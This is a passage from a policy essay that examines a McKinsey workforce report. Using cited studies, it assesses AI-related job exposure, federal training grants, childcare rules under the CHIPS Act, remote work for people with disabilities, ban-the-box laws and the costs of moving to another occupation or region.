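The report expected strong growth in science and technology jobs, and many of its training examples prepared people for computing work. That advice looks riskier now. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. In the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. The gap has widened steadily. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

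McKinsey's forecast could still be right about total demand. Companies may want more technology staff overall while hiring fewer beginners, a group that includes people who retrain as programmers. The payroll study grouped people by age, so it does not show whether an employer would treat a 45-year-old newcomer, who has years of work experience but none in computing, more like a 23-year-old or more like an experienced programmer of the same age.

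The WIOA records support the same conclusion. In the August 2025 version of their study, Hyman and colleagues found that trainees who aimed for jobs with high exposure to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter. This was 29 per cent less than the average gain for trainees who came from highly exposed jobs, whatever they trained for. Training for exposed jobs still raised earnings, but it was usually not the best choice.

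The choice matters most for office workers, the largest group in McKinsey's forecast. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimated that 6.1 million people work in occupations where exposure to AI is high and workers would struggle to adapt if they lost their jobs. Most of these jobs are clerical or administrative. Workers who retrain for junior computing roles could later need to retrain again.

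Health care and the skilled trades look safer. The report projected 5.5 million more health jobs by 2030 and growing demand for electricians. But about 3.5 million of those health jobs were for aides, technicians and wellness workers, and some of the fastest-growing of these pay very little. The economist David Deming, whom Jacobs and Canedy cite, estimated that about 40 per cent of WIOA participants end up in low-wage support jobs such as nursing assistant. Licensed practical nursing courses and electrician apprenticeships are better targets, but they take longer and cost more than a typical voucher covers.

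### The public money available now

The report counted on two federal laws to pay for some of the training. The 2021 infrastructure law provided money for five years, ending in September 2026. In May 2025, the Trump administration cancelled grants under the law's $2.75 billion programme for digital access and skills, a type of training the report had mentioned. The CHIPS Act included money to train semiconductor workers. In August 2025, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit that ran research and workforce programmes under the act.

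After the report came out, Congress created Workforce Pell Grants, which have been available since July 2026 for job-training courses that last at least eight weeks but less than 15. Ordinary Pell Grants generally required a longer course. The new grants could help a cashier who can spare three months but not two years, although she would still have to live without her full wages during the course. The course must be at an eligible college or training school, so a nonprofit such as Generation would generally need to work with one, and its shortest courses would be too short to qualify.

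To receive the grants, a programme must show that at least 70 per cent of its students finish and at least 70 per cent of those who finish find work. These rules should exclude the worst courses. But a course could meet the employment threshold without improving its students' chances of finding work, because about 70 per cent of recent WIOA participants had a job within a year of leaving the system, and most of them had received no training.

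## Can employers recruit overlooked workers, and can workers move to where jobs are growing?

Some people could work in a growing occupation with little or no training, but they can't get to the job, can't work its hours or never get an interview. Ellingrud and colleagues wanted employers to recruit more of them, including mothers, retirees, people with disabilities, rural residents, and people with career gaps or criminal records. They also wanted workers to be able to change occupations and regions more easily.

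Recruiting overlooked workers can conflict with moving displaced workers into growing fields, because a company that fills a vacancy with a retired engineer can't give the same job to a displaced cashier. There was room for both during the labour shortage after the pandemic, but there is less now.

### Childcare, and a mistake about the infrastructure law

Women account for 57 per cent of the transitions in McKinsey's forecast, largely because many work in office support and customer service. In a McKinsey survey, women gave the cost or availability of childcare as their main reason for leaving work voluntarily. Women in low-wage jobs may also feel unable to risk taking a course or changing occupation while they have a family to look after.

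Cheap childcare can bring many mothers into work. In 1997, Quebec began to subsidise it so that parents paid five Canadian dollars a day. The economists Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan compared the province with the rest of Canada and estimated that the policy raised employment among mothers with partners by 7.7 percentage points. They also found that children became more anxious and aggressive, which suggests that the quality of care matters as well as the price. Because the policy covered a whole province at public expense, it supports the report's view that individual employers can't solve the problem.

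The report suggested the 2021 infrastructure law as a template, because it "requires private companies receiving contracts to provide childcare for their workers". It gave no source for this, and the description almost certainly refers to the rules for semiconductor grants under the CHIPS Act, not to the infrastructure law. When the Commerce Department announced those rules in February 2023, 15 months after the infrastructure law was enacted, The 19th (2023), a news site, reported that no federal grant programme had required a childcare proposal before.

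The CHIPS rule was also narrower than the report described. It applied to companies seeking at least $150 million, while smaller applicants were only encouraged to comply, according to Mondaq's *CHIPS in for the Children*. Companies had to submit a plan for giving factory and construction workers access to childcare. They could build a nursery, make an arrangement with an existing one or subsidise parents' fees, according to KSL's *Feds hardwire child care benefits to $39B in CHIPS Act funding*. Five of the first seven grant winners were above the threshold. One of them, Micron, was building a centre for 124 children in Idaho, according to EdSurge's *Microchip Companies Create Child Care Programs to Win Federal Funds* (2024).

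The childcare rule seems to have come from the Commerce Department rather than Congress. NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, a later funding notice from the agency that runs the grants, lists the act's conditions. The list includes training and job opportunities for disadvantaged people but does not mention childcare. A department can drop its own rule without a vote in Congress, so the childcare rule may not last as a model.

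Axios' *Commerce floats changes to CHIPS Act* (2025) reported that by March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was looking for ways to target the childcare requirement. In June, he confirmed that the department was renegotiating grants, according to Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced by July 2026, but the government had released Intel from its project milestones in exchange for a stake in the company. The original grant round closed in June 2024, so no new chip factory can apply under its childcare rule. It is unclear which existing grant holders must still keep their promises.

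### Career gaps and older workers

The report recommended "returnships", which are paid placements for people coming back to work, for women who have taken time off. Its example was a JPMorgan Chase fellowship for women returning to the industry. A returnship could help a former banker who has the skills but must overcome employers' doubts about the gap in her career, though it offers little to a former cashier whose old job is disappearing.

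Screening software creates a similar problem, because it can reject a résumé with an employment gap before anyone reads it. An employer can fix this cheaply by changing the filter. But the manager who reads the résumé may still choose someone without a gap, just as managers often keep choosing graduates after their employer drops a degree requirement.

Older workers often want flexible hours. The report cited a survey in which 68 per cent of people who had retired during the pandemic said they would consider going back to work, though saying so is much easier than accepting a job. Retired respondents valued flexible hours more than pay. Unilever's U-Work scheme gives people a monthly retainer and benefits, and they have free time between assignments. The report recommended such arrangements for businesses trying to keep people with scarce skills, so a 58-year-old office clerk probably has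 more use for AARP's Back to Work 50+, which helps older people train for jobs in demand. The report gave no results for Back to Work 50+.

### Remote work and disability

Remote work for people with disabilities is the proposal with the best evidence. Ellingrud and her co-authors could cite only two press articles for it in 2023. Bloom, Dahl and Rooth tested the idea in *Work from Home and Disability Employment* (2026) by comparing 86 groups of occupations before and after the pandemic. If remote work helps, employment of people with disabilities should have grown most in the occupations where working from home spread most. Working from home rose by 36 percentage points in computing but by only 4 points among teachers.

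The researchers measured remote work among people without disabilities so that the result would not simply reflect disabled workers asking to stay at home. They also excluded anyone who reported a cognitive difficulty, because that group grew sharply after the pandemic and its new members may have had milder difficulties that made it easier for them to work.

Full-time employment of people with physical disabilities rose by about 1 per cent for each percentage point that remote work rose in an occupation. Remote work rose by 9 points on average, which implies a gain of about 9.2 per cent. The total rise in their full-time employment was 13.5 per cent, so remote work explains roughly 68 per cent of it. About 2.5 million people with physical disabilities worked full time before the pandemic, so a 9.2 per cent gain means about 230,000 more people in full-time work.

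The labour shortage of 2022 does not seem to be the main explanation, because the estimate hardly changed when Bloom and colleagues allowed for how fast each occupation was hiring people without disabilities. When they predicted the spread of remote work from a pre-pandemic assessment of which jobs people could do at home, the share that remote work explained rose to 85 per cent.

Part-time employment did not change, and the estimate for all employment was smaller and less certain. Wages of workers with disabilities fell by 1.4 per cent in occupations with a lot of remote work and rose by 2.5 per cent in other occupations. The researchers think wages fell because remote work made more people with disabilities willing to take those jobs. If the cause had been that employers wanted to hire more of them, wages should have risen.

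Bloom and his co-authors found no similar gain by sex, age, race or education, so remote work may do less for women and older workers than the report hoped. It also doesn't help a cashier with a bad back unless she can first move into a job that people can do at home. However, the study also found that people who became disabled while employed were 11 per cent more likely to be working a year later than such people were before the pandemic. Employers may therefore be able to use remote work to keep experienced staff as well as recruit new ones.

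Employers can withdraw the remote work they introduced for all staff. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to bring staff back to the office full time, although official guidance allowed exemptions for disability. Amazon and JPMorgan Chase called their office staff back five days a week early that year. Employees with disabilities can still ask to work from home as a "reasonable accommodation" under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but before the pandemic, regulators and courts mostly ruled that employers did not have to agree. A worker who needs an exception is therefore in a weaker position than one whose whole team works remotely.

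### Criminal records

The report praised companies such as Amazon and JPMorgan Chase for being willing to consider some people with criminal records case by case. It also described Homeboy Industries, whose 18-month programme is more intensive than most employers could offer. Each year, hundreds of former gang members and people who have been in prison go through the programme, which includes work in Homeboy's own businesses.

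Many governments have tried a simpler policy called "ban the box", after the box that applicants tick if they have a criminal record. These laws make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask about it. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the policy by sending about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the rules changed. They varied whether each man had a felony conviction and whether his name was typical of Black or white Americans.

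Employers that asked about criminal records were 63 per cent more likely to call applicants without one, so the question was a serious barrier. But when companies removed it, the gap between white and similar Black applicants grew. White applicants had received 7 per cent more calls before the change, and received 43 per cent more afterwards. Agan and Starr concluded that employers who could no longer see records were using race to guess who had one, and exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates.

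It is less clear whether the laws reduce Black men's employment overall. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, estimated that they lowered employment by 3.4 percentage points among young, low-skilled Black men and 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected mistakes in how that study had recorded the laws. The results from the original survey stayed much the same, but a much larger government survey showed no clear effect, although a real fall of that size should have appeared in both.

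Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They found no consistent effect on the employment of Black, white or Hispanic men without four-year degrees, except that employment fell among young Hispanic men where the laws covered all state and local government jobs. Weak enforcement may be one reason. In 2016, about a fifth of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the banned question on their application forms.

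These findings are compatible with the experiment because Agan and Starr counted calls from particular employers, and a man ignored by one company may find work at another. Their result is still a good reason for an employer not to remove the question without changing anything else.

The report proposed reviewing applicants with criminal records case by case. In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied an employer that tried this, the University of Texas Medical Branch. In 2014, it stopped asking about records before making a conditional offer, limited the grounds for withdrawing an offer, and required officials to assess each person individually. The researchers examined nearly 23,000 applications that had reached the offer stage and found little or no change in how often people with records received offers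 or passed the final check.

This result is discouraging, but it comes from one employer with no comparison group, and the applicants were more educated than the general population. A hospital also has unusual reasons for caution, such as its employees' access to drugs and vulnerable patients. The new rules still excluded almost everyone with a violent or sexual offence.

Reducing the employer's risk looks more promising. For *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2023) worked with a staffing platform, where managers' choices could determine whether people with records were able to accept their jobs. At first, 39 per cent of businesses were willing to allow this. The share rose above 50 per cent when the platform offered insurance against crime and accidents, a single review of the worker's past performance, or a background check covering only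 the last year. Wage subsidies could achieve the same increase, but at a much higher cost.

The platform then began offering the insurance, which opened more than 12,000 jobs to people with convictions by August 2021, according to *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record* (Ricchezza, 2022). They could apply for that many jobs but may have gotten far fewer. Still, insurance is a more specific proposal than asking managers to be open-minded, and a company can buy it without waiting for a new law.

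### Moving to another occupation

Ellingrud and colleagues advised companies to work out which skills workers in shrinking occupations could use in other jobs, recruit from declining industries and train their own staff for growing roles. For example, a customer service agent in a hospital call centre who became a medical assistant would move from a field that Ellingrud and colleagues expected to shrink to one they expected to grow.

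The agent already knows how to calm an upset caller, explain rules clearly and record personal details without mistakes. She would have to learn to take blood pressure, prepare patients for examinations and perhaps draw blood. The hospital could list these missing skills and teach her only those.

But the move may hardly be worth it if she has to pay for the training herself. Median pay in May 2024 was about $44,200 for medical assistants and $42,800 for customer service representatives, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the course cost her $5,000, she would need more than three years to recover it from the extra $1,400 a year, even before counting tax and any wages she lost while studying.

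An internal transfer makes more sense for her. The hospital could keep paying her while she learned, and it already knows whether she is reliable and kind to patients. This only works if an employer has both kinds of job. A company that runs only call centres has no medical assistants, so its staff would need a hospital willing to recruit from outside health care.

Skill mapping can also lead workers into occupations that are losing jobs. The agent could move to the hospital's admissions desk with almost no training because the work is similar. But the admissions job is in office support, which the report projected would lose even more jobs than customer service. An employer needs to check future demand as well as the overlap in skills.

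As evidence that bigger job moves benefit workers, the report cited McKinsey's earlier study of job histories, in which the boldest moves brought the largest pay rises. But people usually make such a move because someone has offered them more money. A clerk whose job has just disappeared may have no offer, so she could fare much worse.

### Moving to another region

Remote hiring could bring jobs to rural areas without anyone moving. The report's main evidence was that many city residents had moved to smaller towns during the pandemic and kept their jobs. This shows that people can do city jobs from a small town, but not that employers will hire people who already live there. Many of the remote jobs open to someone without a degree are in customer service or clerical work, so a rural worker who took one could soon need to change occupation again.

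The report also mentioned towns that pay people to move in. One of the best-known American schemes, Tulsa Remote, offers $10,000 to people who move to Tulsa, Oklahoma. Applicants must be able to do their job from anywhere, which rules out cashiers, cooks and factory workers. Such payments may help the town by bringing in residents who spend money there, but they do little for the workers most likely to lose their jobs.

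Germany has helped a more relevant group by paying moving and travel costs for unemployed people who take jobs far from home. The economists Marco Caliendo, Steffen Künn and Robert Mahlstedt compared areas whose job centres differed in how generously they gave this help. They found that people who moved with the help got better-paid and more stable jobs than they would have otherwise. Their method reduces the risk that the result only reflects more ambitious people choosing to move. The finding applies only to people who were willing to move once someone covered the cost, which might exclude a parent who relies on grandparents for childcare.

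For people who stay in rural areas, the 2021 infrastructure law provided $42.45 billion to extend broadband. In June 2025, the Commerce Department ended the programme's preference for fibre, which made it easier for states to choose cheaper satellite and wireless connections. These should reach remote homes sooner, though they may be less reliable for someone on video calls all day.

People also need to be able to afford a connection and know how to use it. The law had funded a discount of up to $30 a month on internet bills for about 23 million households, but the money ran out in 2024. The cancelled digital-skills grants were meant to help people learn to use the internet. States can still pay for both kinds of help themselves, but the federal support the report relied on is now much narrower.
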